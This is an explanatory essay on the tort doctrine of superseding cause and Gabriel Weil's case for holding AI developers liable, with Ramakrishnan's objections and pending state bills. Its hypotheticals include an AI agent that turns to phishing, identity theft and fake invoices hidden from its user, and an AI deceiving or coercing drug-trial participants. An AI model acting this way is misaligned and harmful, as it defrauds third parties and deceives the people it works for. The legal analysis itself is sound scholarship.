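# Gabriel Weil on Superseding Cause and AI Developers' Liability

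## When another person's act ends a defendant's liability

In US law, a superseding cause is an act or event that comes after a defendant's conduct, helps cause the harm, and ends the defendant's liability for it. The doctrine is part of tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages over civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Judges developed it in cases about derailed trains, hotel fires and stolen cars. It now matters for artificial intelligence because when someone uses an AI model to commit a crime, the victim can sue the company that developed the model, and the company can argue that the crime was a superseding cause. Gabriel Weil, a US tort scholar, argues that courts should interpret foreseeability (whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of this kind) broadly enough that this defense fails more often.

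Suppose a man with a grudge asks an AI model how to burn down a shop without getting caught. The model gives him a workable plan, he follows it, and a tenant asleep upstairs is badly burned. The police catch the man, but he has no money, so the tenant sues the developer, which can afford to pay. The developer argues that it isn't liable because the man set the fire.

### Where that answer fits in a negligence claim

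The tenant's most likely claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc.* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court listed its four elements as duty, breach, causation and actual injury. Causation requires both factual cause and proximate cause. No one disputes the burns, so only duty, breach and causation are contested.

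A duty of care is the legal obligation to take care towards others, and if the judge finds none, the claim ends. Much of the guidance comes from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of case law. As Benjamin Zipursky explains in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (2009), section 7 of the Third Restatement says that anyone whose conduct risks physical harm owes this duty by default, and that judges should make exceptions only for whole classes of cases, for stated reasons of principle or policy. The drafters wanted juries to decide whether harm was foreseeable, and disapproved of judges who find no duty because it looks unforeseeable. Some courts still find no duty for that reason. In Connecticut, a judge deciding on duty starts with whether the defendant could have foreseen the specific harm, which the jury also decides under proximate cause.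 So a developer may get to argue at the start of a case that it couldn't have foreseen the arsonist. Judges have refused to find a duty in some suits over sales of guns and cars.

Breach means carelessness. Under section 3 of the Third Restatement, the main factors are the foreseeable likelihood and severity of the harm and the burden of precautions. Judge Learned Hand expressed the same idea as a formula in 1947: conduct is careless when B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. For example, if a hypothetical $1 million filter would remove a 10 percent chance of a $50 million loss, leaving it out is careless because $1 million is less than the expected loss of $5 million. The calculation is the same when a criminal would cause the harm. Under section 302B of the Second Restatement, conduct can be negligent because it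 creates an unreasonable risk that someone else will deliberately cause harm.

A factual cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. In *Snell*, a taxi driver left his cab unlocked with the key in the ignition, and two teenagers stole it and ran down a woman on the sidewalk. Without the key there would have been no theft and no injury, so neither side disputed factual cause. An AI developer has more grounds to dispute it. If the arsonist could have found the same plan in a library book in ten minutes, the tenant may be unable to show that the model made any difference. The claim would then fail before the court considered whether the arsonist's crime ends the developer's liability.

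Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough tied to the risk the defendant created. The law needs some such limit because factual causes run back forever. The Third Restatement renamed it "scope of liability", and section 29 restricts liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct tortious. Zipursky retells the standard example, in which a father hands his child a loaded gun and she drops it on someone's foot. Handing her the gun led to the injury, but it was careless because she might fire it. An unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the father is not liable for the injury. A defendant who argues "He set the fire, we didn't" is mostly arguing about this limit.

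### From intervening act to superseding cause

The arson is an intervening act, one that comes after the defendant's conduct and helps to cause the harm. Most intervening acts don't end the defendant's liability. The few that do are called superseding causes, which section 440 of the Second Restatement defines to include the act of a third person "or other force". In an AI case, that force might be the model. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a piece in the Texas Law Review, reports a suggestion that a learning system could behave so unpredictably that its conduct would be a superseding cause.

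Section 442 lists factors for deciding which intervening acts end a defendant's liability. Justice Brister of Texas, in *Dew v. Crown Derrick Erectors, Inc.* (2006), called them "broad and rather amorphous", and the rules on deliberate wrongdoing are much more useful. In an illustration to Section 442B, someone carelessly leaves a hole in a public sidewalk. Whoever left the hole is liable if a passer-by clumsily knocks a pedestrian into it, but not if the passer-by pushes her in on purpose, even though her injuries are the same. Leaving a hole open is careless because people might fall in by accident, not because someone might push them in.

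Under Section 448, another person's crime or intentional tort is by default a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity for it. Under a broad exception, the defendant remains liable if they realized, or should have realized, that such an opportunity was likely to arise and that someone might take it.

The central rule, in section 449, is that another person's act does not end the defendant's liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless. This holds even when the act is a crime. A night watchman who sleeps through a burglary cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because he was hired to guard against burglars. Likewise, if a developer was careless because its model would predictably help people commit arson, the arson does not end the developer's liability.

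Section 449 still leaves defendants plenty to argue. It does not help a plaintiff against a developer that took reasonable care, and otherwise the outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the hazard. The Connecticut Supreme Court compared several of the state's cases. A department store with poor lighting and security in its garage, in a high-crime area, could be liable when a robber murdered a customer there. A landowner was not liable for a sexual assault behind his overgrown bushes, because nothing in his experience connected bushes with violent crime. When a driver left keys in an unlocked car, a thief's bad driving may have been foreseeable, but it was not foreseeable that he would travel elsewhere, rob a store and assault someone inside.

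David Owen gives a starker pair of rulings in *Figuring Foreseeability* (2009). One federal court held that makers of fertilizer could not reasonably have foreseen the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Another held that the maker of an airliner might have foreseen that an insecure cockpit would help hijackers endanger people on the ground, as happened on September 11, 2001. Both rulings may be right, but it is hard to explain their different outcomes with a definition of "foreseeable." Owen still defends the concept because, he argues, blaming people for harm makes no sense unless they could have foreseen it.

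The Third Restatement's rule is simpler. Under section 34, when an independent act is also a factual cause, the defendant remains liable for harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct tortious, which is the same test as in section 29. H2O's *Proximate Cause*, a unit in an online casebook, describes the results as much the same as under sections 448 and 449, but they can differ. Zipursky points out that it is foreseeable that a child will drop a gun, so a loose foreseeability test would make the father liable for the injured foot, while the section 29 test would not. An AI developer facing an odd kind of misuse would prefer the section 29 test.

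### A gasoline spill and a pile of trash

Courts were once less willing to impose liability. One night in June 1907, a railroad tank car derailed in Louisville, Kentucky, and gasoline ran down the gutters for hours. At about half past eleven, Charles Duerr struck a match, and the explosion threw John Watson out of bed and broke his jaw. Duerr testified that he was lighting a cigar and knew nothing about the gas. But the railroad had fired him that morning, and two witnesses said that twenty minutes before the blast he had proposed setting "the damn thing on fire".

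The trial judge decided that Duerr had acted maliciously and ordered a verdict for the railroad. The Kentucky Court of Appeals reversed in *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & R.R. Co.* (1910), but only because Duerr's state of mind was a question for the jury. The court held that the railroad was liable if Duerr had been careless, since someone was sure to strike a match, but not if he had been malicious, because a defendant is "not bound to anticipate the criminal acts of others". This distinction is odd, because the railroad's carelessness, the gas in the street and Watson's injury are the same either way.

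Eighty-one years later, in *Britton v. Wooten* (1991), the same state's highest court abandoned the rule. Employees of a grocery in Louisa, Kentucky, had allegedly stacked trash against the building as high as the eaves, in breach of the fire code. A fire started in the trash and burned the building down. An arson investigator thought someone had set it, and the tenant who ran the store argued that a criminal's act relieved him of liability. The Kentucky Supreme Court called this an "archaic doctrine" that had been "rejected everywhere". Relying on sections 302B, 448 and 449, it held that if the employees had piled the trash negligently and the trash helped the fire spread, the source of the spark was not a superseding cause. Three justices agreed only with the result, so the opinion's sweeping language did not have unanimous support.

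Two passages in *Britton* fit AI better than they fit a grocery store. The first discusses a 1977 federal case against the maker of the acrylic fiber in a hotel's carpet, which was allegedly so flammable that it sped an arsonist's fire. The company sold a product and never met the arsonist, but the court still applied ordinary foreseeability to his act. The second comes from a treatise by Harper, James and Gray, who wrote that when conduct exposes people to risk from a large and indeterminate group, some crime may be likely even though few members of the group will commit one. The users of an AI model, who can number in the millions, fit that description much more closely than the people walking past a dumpster in Louisa.

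The superseding-cause defense is narrower than it once was, but courts still recognize it. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company, LLC* (2023), a drunk passenger attacked a cab driver over a $6.50 fare. Jose Garcia heard the driver's cries and tried to help, and the passenger beat him, took the cab and ran him over with it. Garcia argued that the company should have fitted a partition and cameras. An intermediate court accepted that the beating was foreseeable but treated the theft of the cab, and its use as a weapon, as superseding causes. The state supreme court reinstated the jury's verdict for Garcia. It said that a defendant can be liable without foreseeing exactly how an injury would happen, and that judges should take the question from the jury only in the clearest cases. But it also restated the old limit that a crime that was not reasonably foreseeable may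 still be a superseding cause.

### Strict liability and the thieves of Anchorage

A plaintiff who cannot prove carelessness may try strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. It attaches to abnormally dangerous activities, uncommon ones that stay highly risky even when done with care, such as blasting. Section 520 of the Second Restatement contains six factors for identifying them:

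- how likely harm is
- how serious it would be
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Section 519(2) limits strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. The Washington Court of Appeals (1984) quoted it in a case about explosives.

Under section 522, the defendant stays liable when an innocent, negligent or reckless third party sets off the harm. The section does not list intentional acts, and according to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016), part of a guide to Missouri law, the Restatement takes no position on them.

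Four young men broke into an explosives store outside Anchorage and set off about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings more than two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable. It relied on a century of decisions about explosives and did not require the six-factor analysis.

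The companies argued that the thieves were a superseding cause. The court agreed that the defense exists under strict liability too, but rejected it on the facts. The companies knew that thieves had broken into their magazines at least six times before. Burning or blowing up a place to cover a theft was not "highly extraordinary", and an explosion was exactly the harm that storing explosives threatened. *Yukon* is therefore weaker authority than it first appears for someone suing over an AI model. Even if a court called the developer's activity abnormally dangerous, the plaintiff would still have to show that the crime was not highly extraordinary. Not every court treated thefts of explosives this way. In *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co.* (1981), the Indiana Supreme Court cited its own earlier ruling, in a negligent storage suit, that a fourteen-year-old's theft of a blasting cap was the cause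 of a younger child's injury.

### Who pays the criminal's share

If the tenant wins, the amount the developer owes depends on apportionment, the division of responsibility for one harm among several defendants. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the entire award from any liable defendant. Under several-only liability, each defendant pays no more than its own share of the fault. The difference matters mainly when a defendant can't pay. If the criminal has no money, the developer covers his share under joint and several liability, while the victim bears that loss under several-only liability.

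This also helps to explain why the superseding-cause defense exists. Connecticut used to have joint and several liability, and a defendant who paid could not recover anything from the others, so a company with a small share of the fault could end up paying all the damages. The Connecticut Supreme Court describes the defense as partly a way of softening that rule. After the legislature introduced proportionate shares in 1986, the court dropped the defense for cases where the later act was merely negligent. It kept the defense for crimes because the state's statute does not allow juries to divide damages between a negligent defendant and a reckless or intentional one. In Connecticut, then, the developer in the arson case would owe either all the damages or none, and would have a strong reason to press the defense.

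Elsewhere juries can split fault between a careless defendant and a criminal, and the drafters of the Third Restatement thought this had reduced the need for "aggressive use of superseding cause". The jury in *Garcia* set damages at $1,605,000 and assigned 45 percent of the fault to the cab company and 55 percent to the attacker. Under a joint and several rule, Garcia could collect the full amount from the company. Under a several-only rule, he could collect $722,250 from the company and would have to pursue the attacker for the other $882,750. If a jury divided the fault for the fire in the same way under a several-only rule, the tenant could defeat the superseding-cause defense and still fail to collect 55 percent of the damages.

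## Weil's case for keeping AI developers liable

Weil, who teaches at Touro University's law school in New York, is more interested in what AI companies do before harm happens than in compensating victims. In January 2024 he posted a paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the prospect of liability could make developers more cautious, but that US tort law would have to change first. He has since retitled it *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and it is forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review.

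Weil starts from the premise that AI development creates risks for people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Economists call such a cost a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever creates it pay, for example through a tax on pollution. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil says that taxing carbon makes sense because it is easy to measure how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk, and very hard to trace a particular flood to a particular emission. With AI, he thinks, nobody can say in advance how much risk a given model adds, but after someone gets hurt it will often be possible to trace the injury to a particular system and the company that built it. He therefore considers lawsuits a better tool than a tax for AI.

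Weil thinks negligence suits against AI developers will often fail. In his *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), given to Rhode Island legislators, he compares AI development to driving an SUV. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver should have bought a smaller car. He expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, asking whether the developer left out some well-established safety technique that would have prevented the injury. In his own summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that not building or releasing the system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution under current law. A developer that used every established technique could therefore win a negligence suit even if it released a system that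 nobody knows how to make safe.

Weil's main answer to this is strict liability; foreseeability is a separate point. The paper's abstract lists "a capacious concept of foreseeability", for evaluating proximate cause, among several changes to tort doctrine, but it doesn't define the phrase or mention superseding causes or misuse. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a mid-2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Weil said that when a misaligned system (one that does something its user didn't want) injures a third party, developers should be liable for all foreseeable harms, on "a fairly broad conception of foreseeability".

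### The argument in steps

Weil makes some of the steps that lead from the claim that developers should bear the risk to the claim that courts should read foreseeability broadly, and the other steps are inferences from the doctrine.

1. Weil's premise: training and deploying advanced AI creates risks to third parties that developers do not bear.
2. Weil's premise: companies take too much risk when other people bear the cost, and they become more careful if they expect to pay.
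3. Weil's premise: negligence law won't reliably create that expectation, because the plaintiff has to point to a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.
4. Inference: strict liability doesn't completely solve this, because the plaintiff still has to prove proximate cause.
5. Inference: a developer can rarely predict the particular harmful act that a model or a user will commit, but can often predict the kind of act.
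6. Weil's conclusion: courts should adopt a capacious concept of foreseeability when they evaluate proximate cause.
7. Inference: an act of a predictable kind is then not a superseding cause merely because nobody could have predicted the details.

The fourth step follows from the Anchorage explosives case, where the superseding-cause defense was available even under strict liability.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, explains the difficulty: a developer can't predict which falsehood a model will produce in response to a new input, and a user can't predict the steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. The paper also reports other scholars' reply that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when single instances are not. It accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but says it doesn't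 settle how to divide fault among several parties.

The seventh step is less radical than it may sound, since Colorado's highest court took the same view in *Garcia*. The harder question is how general the class can be. If "someone will do something harmful with the model" is enough, almost nothing falls outside the class and proximate cause no longer limits liability.

Weil accepts that developers' liability has a limit. In the 2024 article, he imagines that Meta releases the weights of a model, Llama 4, so that anyone can download and modify it. If terrorists use a modified version to build a bioweapon, he thinks Meta could plausibly be liable. In his second example, Chinese labs learn from Llama 4, OpenAI feels pressure to move faster, and OpenAI then releases a system that hurts people. Weil calls it "just not plausible" to hold Meta liable for that. Both harms are foreseeable in the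 everyday sense, since people have discussed each at length. So even a broad concept of foreseeability needs some other test of how closely the harm is tied to the release, and the two examples don't provide one.

Another article, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, proposes clear rules favorable to plaintiffs at the duty stage but would leave breach and proximate cause to the facts of each case so that liability doesn't extend too far. Weil's proposal would loosen the proximate cause requirement, which the article would keep as a limit.

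### When the model does the harm

Weil's firmest claim concerns autonomous model action, meaning harmful conduct by an AI system that no user or developer intended. In an example he gave on the Cognitive Revolution, someone tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, with no other instructions. The agent decides that the easiest way to make money is to send phishing emails, steal people's identities and run up charges on their credit cards. It sends the user fake invoices from a legitimate business, and the user would not uncover the fraud even by taking reasonable care.

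The victims can't win a suit against the user, who was careful, and they may not win one against the developer unless they can identify an available technique that would have stopped the agent. Weil thinks the developer should pay anyway, because a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. He applies the same reasoning to an agent that scams people for a purpose of its own, such as paying for a scientific experiment.

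The broad reading of foreseeability matters here because a developer might argue that the agent's turn to fraud was so bizarre that it was a superseding cause. If courts accepted this argument, the most surprising misbehavior would be the least likely to lead to liability, even though unpredictable systems are the ones Weil worries about.

Courts could hold AI developers strictly liable by treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He doesn't expect judges to accept the idea quickly. In an online reply to a critic, he quoted the paper's statement that treating any software project this way would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", though he insisted that it would still fit the reasons for having the category. But in the later interview, he said it would not be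 a significant innovation if courts understood the risks as he does.

Weil would limit developers' liability for what he calls capabilities failures, such as a self-driving car crashing or a medical system missing a diagnosis. He would hold the system to the standard that applies to a human driver or doctor, because a tougher rule could delay technology that prevents injuries on average. He is also less concerned about harm to users, who at least chose the product.

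### The Rhode Island and New York bills

Courts can't announce a rule before a suitable case arrives, and Weil worries that companies will make the important decisions before the first cases are over. He has therefore worked with legislators in two states. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), or H 5224, and the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or A 8833, contain nearly the same rule. A developer is strictly liable for an injury to a non-user if two conditions hold:

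- The model's conduct caused the injury and would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind did it.
- Neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Fraud and battery depend on a state of mind, which an AI system may not have. Under the bills, if a person who acted as the system did would have had the relevant intent, the court presumes that the system had it too, unless the developer's evidence persuades the court or jury otherwise. A developer can't simply argue that AI systems have no mental states. The bills exclude defamation, and developers have a defense if the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job or if the injury came from a mere capabilities failure.

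In February 2026, Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). This new version differs from the earlier bills in important ways.

| | 2025 bills | Rhode Island, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million; Rhode Island adds some modified versions | Any AI system |
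| Injured people covered | Non-users | Anyone |
| Strict liability does not apply if | A user or intermediary intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | A user or intermediary intended the conduct, or it resulted from their negligence |
| Effect of the two defenses | They defeat strict liability | They defeat all liability, including under existing law |

The third row shows an odd result of the 2025 wording. As the public learns more about AI agents that commit fraud, it becomes easier to say that a user could have foreseen the fraud, in which case the developer escapes strict liability. A broad concept of foreseeability, applied to the user, would therefore protect the developer. The 2026 wording mostly avoids this, because a user who knows about the danger and supervises the agent carefully is not negligent.

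The last row favors developers. Under the 2026 bill, a company that carelessly left out a safeguard could defeat even an ordinary negligence claim by showing that its model did as well as a careful human would have. The drafting is also untidy, because both defenses refer to a "covered model", a term from the 2025 bill that the new one does not define.

All three bills still require proximate cause, but they measure it from a different starting point. TechNet, a technology industry group, objects in *HB 8052* (2026), its letter opposing the Rhode Island bill, that it is exceptionally hard to trace an injury to a specific development decision. That is a real problem in a negligence suit, but the Rhode Island bill's test is whether the AI system's conduct caused the injury, so the plaintiff doesn't need to identify a bad decision by the developer. That wording also makes it hard for the developer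 to call the model's own conduct a superseding cause, because the causal chain begins with that conduct. A later event could still break the chain. If the phishing agent sold a victim's address and the buyer went there and attacked her, a court would have to decide whether the attack was a superseding cause.

None of the bills had passed at last report. On February 11, 2025, the date on Weil's testimony, a House committee recommended holding the first Rhode Island bill for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). A Senate version received the same recommendation in March, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). As of April 2026, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) was another recommendation for further study, on March 26. The New York bill was still in committee in February 2026. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists its last action as a January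 7 referral to the Assembly's science and technology committee.

### When a user does the harm

These bills would not help the tenant in the arson case, because the arsonist intended the fire. Weil told Rhode Island legislators that the 2025 bill would not increase developers' liability for misuse, meaning a person's deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm. Existing negligence law would still apply.

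This was partly a political choice. Weil had watched the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and he thought liability for misuse made such bills easy to attack. Opponents can ask whether the maker of a steak knife should pay for a stabbing. They would find it much harder to argue that a company shouldn't pay when its system does something the user never intended. Weil told the Cognitive Revolution that he favors some liability for misuse, and that a negligence standard may not be strong enough.

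Weil starts with the ordinary negligence question of whether some reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. If so, the developer should be liable, whether or not its competitors take that precaution, because a whole industry can be careless. If not, he would go beyond negligence and impose strict liability only where the activity's external risks are greater than its externalized benefits, which are gains to society for which the developer is not paid.

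An example shows the reason for the condition. Suppose a company releases a model for free. Other people gain $10 million from it, criminals use it to do $3 million of damage, and no safeguard can reduce the damage without ruining the model. The release leaves society $7 million better off, but under strict liability the company would pay $3 million and receive nothing, so it would not release the model. If the damage were $12 million, the release would do more harm than good, and Weil would want strict liability to discourage it. For autonomous action, he generally prefers to subsidize the benefits and use liability to address the risks. He is more cautious about misuse because the same capability often produces both the benefits and the risks.

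This is narrower than liability for all foreseeable misuse. A developer might be certain that criminals will use its model and still owe their victims nothing, provided it took reasonable precautions and the model's externalized benefits exceeded its external risks. Foreseeability defeats the superseding cause defense, but the plaintiff must still have a claim. In the interview, Weil linked the broad conception of foreseeability specifically to misalignment. The paper's abstract refers more generally to "cases of AI harm", so one can fairly infer from the paper that the broad conception also applies to misuse, though Weil did not say so in the interview.

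The interviewer asked Weil about a man who discusses a killing spree with a chatbot, gets some vague encouragement and goes ahead. Weil doubted that strict liability should apply, since the system only talked and a human did the killing, but he suggested that a developer might be liable if its system had no way of reporting such a threat. The tenant has a better case than that man's victims, because the arsonist received a workable plan. On Weil's approach, the tenant would first try to show that a reasonable safeguard would have made the model refuse. A broad reading of foreseeability would then prevent the arsonist's crime from relieving the developer of liability.

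Users routinely get around the safeguards on closed models, and Weil thinks nothing a developer does will be very effective against misuse of open-weight models. He considers it plausible that developers should always be liable for misuse of open-weight models, but says it depends on how much good open weights do. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that victims could potentially sue the original developer, a company that modified the model and a company that deployed it. Companies that deal with each other can settle by contract who pays. The developer of an open-weight model often has no contract with the people who use it, so how a court divides responsibility matters more.

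### A $200,000 safeguard

An invented example shows how the superseding-cause defense and apportionment affect what a developer does. Suppose a released model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping a user with no money commit a $500 million crime, for an expected loss of $500,000 a year. A safeguard costing $200,000 a year would reduce that chance by 80 percent, preventing $400,000 of expected loss a year. Under Learned Hand's formula, leaving out the safeguard would be negligent.

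If courts always treat the crime as a superseding cause, the developer pays nothing with or without the safeguard, so a company interested only in profit skips it. If the developer is liable for the full loss, the safeguard saves it $400,000, so the company buys it. This assumes the company can pay $500 million. For catastrophes too large for any company or insurer to cover, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse.

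A fully liable developer would buy this safeguard under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the victims bear the remaining $100,000 of expected loss because the developer has taken reasonable care. Strict liability puts that loss on the developer, which gives it a reason to look for further protection, including techniques too new for a court to require. This is one of Weil's main arguments for strict liability.

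If the crime is not a superseding cause, but the state has several-only liability and the jury assigns the developer 30 percent of the fault, the safeguard saves the developer only 30 percent of $400,000, or $120,000. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer skips it. The criminal is responsible for the other 70 percent but can't pay, so the threat of liability has no effect on that part of the loss. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer expected a share above 50 percent. Even the 45 percent that the jury assigned to the cab company in *Garcia* would save the developer only $180,000.

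Apportionment can therefore undo the effect of narrowing the defense. In a state with joint and several liability where developers still win with the superseding-cause defense in 40 percent of cases, a developer expects to pay the whole loss in the other 60 percent. The safeguard would save it $240,000, so it buys the safeguard. In a several-only state that had abolished the defense, a developer with a 30 percent share would still not buy it.

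## Objections to developer liability, and the replies

The $200,000 safeguard was easy to justify because only the developer bore its cost. Real safeguards also block requests from people who mean no harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan bases much of his case against strict liability on this loss of legitimate uses.

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack from it, breaks into a crypto wallet and steals the money. In his other example, a model makes sending email much more efficient, and a criminal uses it to spread malware to far more computers. He thinks virtually no court would hold the developer liable in either case just for releasing the model.

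Both crimes are foreseeable in a general way, since anyone who teaches programming to millions of people will teach some who use it to steal. A broad reading of foreseeability would defeat the superseding-cause defense, and if strict liability also applied, the developer would have few defenses left. The examples show why Weil would apply strict liability to misuse only where the external risks exceed the externalized benefits.

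### Benefits that nobody pays for

Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model causes but receives only part of the benefit the model provides. Ramakrishnan considers this a problem for any useful activity, and a bigger one for general-purpose models, which he compares to computers and the internet. For example, people may ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer to hurt themselves, it will train the model to refuse far too often. It may also avoid whole markets, for instance by selling to businesses instead of consumers, some of whom have mental health problems.

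Strict liability can lead a developer to buy a safeguard that costs society more than it saves. Suppose the safeguard in the example, which costs $200,000 a year and prevents $400,000 of expected loss, also blocks harmless requests worth $600,000 a year to users, who pay the developer nothing for them. Society gives up $800,000 to prevent a loss of $400,000. A strictly liable developer still buys the safeguard, because it spends $200,000 and avoids $400,000 in damages. Under negligence, a court could count the lost $600,000 as part of the burden of the precaution and find that omitting the safeguard was reasonable. If the court counted only the developer's own costs, the developer would have the same incentive to buy the safeguard as under strict liability.

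Weil's answer is to reward the benefits separately, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. He thinks excusing companies from liability for the harm they cause is a badly targeted way to encourage innovation.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what a company does with a particular capability. In the example, the developer receives a $600,000 annual grant for releasing the model with or without the safeguard, so it still buys the safeguard. To change that decision, the grant would have to depend on keeping available the capability that the safeguard blocks. Installing the safeguard would then cost the developer another $600,000 in lost grant money, so the developer would leave it out. Somebody would have to set a grant like this for medicine doses, for code that a criminal could misuse, and for every other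 capability with both innocent and harmful uses. He doubts that a legislature will do this, or that it should.

That seems right, but how much it matters depends on the safeguards. Weil argues that where developers can reduce risk substantially without losing much of the benefit, liability mostly pushes them to do so. In the example, buying the safeguard is good for society as long as it blocks less than $200,000 of benefit. A filter for pathogen design probably meets that kind of test more easily than a filter for medical questions.

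### Risks too varied or too large to insure

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list most of the ways it might go wrong, as a company whose model only reads X-rays can. Ramakrishnan argues that this makes the risk hard to insure as well as hard to foresee. In his example, a university carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university may be liable, but not the original developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court similarly doubted that component makers could insure against the unknown dangers of every product that might contain their parts.

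Insurers don't need to predict each accident to sell a policy. Anat Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that companies like Munich Re and Vouch already cover AI risks. But insurers do need some idea of how often losses happen, which is hard to get for a capability that is only a month old. Weil would use this difficulty to limit deployment. He proposes that legislatures require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover its model, or investors to put up the money, couldn't deploy it.

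Some disasters would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan gives figures for a company that has $5 billion in assets and can choose among three safety programs for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The last two columns follow from his figures, since the company can't lose more than its $5 billion.

| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected damage | Expected payment by a strictly liable company |
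|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected damage. Under strict liability, the company does best with the basic program, at a total expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a reason to do more, because a company that takes enough care may escape liability. The company would choose the advanced program if a jury would accept it as reasonable care, since it would then spend $50 million and expect to pay no damages. But under Learned Hand's formula, reasonable care would mean the comprehensive program. If the jury insists on that, the company wouldn't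 comply on these figures, because it would have to spend $190 million more than on the basic program to avoid an expected $50 million in damages.

Weil would make the company pay earlier, after a smaller accident. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss was $2 billion, and Weil would award each victim another $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensatory award. He admits that current doctrine requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples. His method also fails if no smaller accident happens before the catastrophe.

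### Gun shops, explosives and hacking tools

Courts have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous item as an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, not the result of someone's improper use. The Third Restatement's drafters reason the same way about gun sales.

The companies in the Anchorage case were strictly liable for an explosion that thieves set off, but they were storing the explosives. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers is closer to their position than one that releases the model's weights for download. The first still possesses the model when a criminal uses it, while the second has given up control, as a gun shop does when it sells a gun.

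Under section 20 of the Third Restatement, an activity in common usage can't be abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, including foreign ones, which would make the "abnormally dangerous" label harder to defend. This would be odd, because a plaintiff's case would get weaker as more companies took the same risk.

A legislature could ignore these precedents, but it would still have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan asks about the cases between sending email efficiently, which isn't, and designing new pathogens, which is. If a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own qualifies, does one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code? He sees no way to draw the line except by weighing the harm each capability is likely to cause against the reasons for releasing it, which a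 court already does in a negligence case. The answer can also change, because once many attackers have hacking tools, openly releasing another one may help defenders more than attackers.

The Rhode Island and New York bills avoid this difficulty by basing liability on a model's conduct instead of its capabilities, but they do not cover misuse, where a court would most need the line.

### Negligence without immunity

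Some people in the industry would limit liability much further. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that only specific applications, not the underlying models, should give rise to liability. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that developers should have no liability for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He wants negligence to be the main basis for suing them, so his dispute with Weil is largely over strict liability. Supporters of negligence have some reason to welcome Weil's reading of foreseeability, because a negligence claim over misuse can't succeed if the user's crime is automatically a superseding cause.

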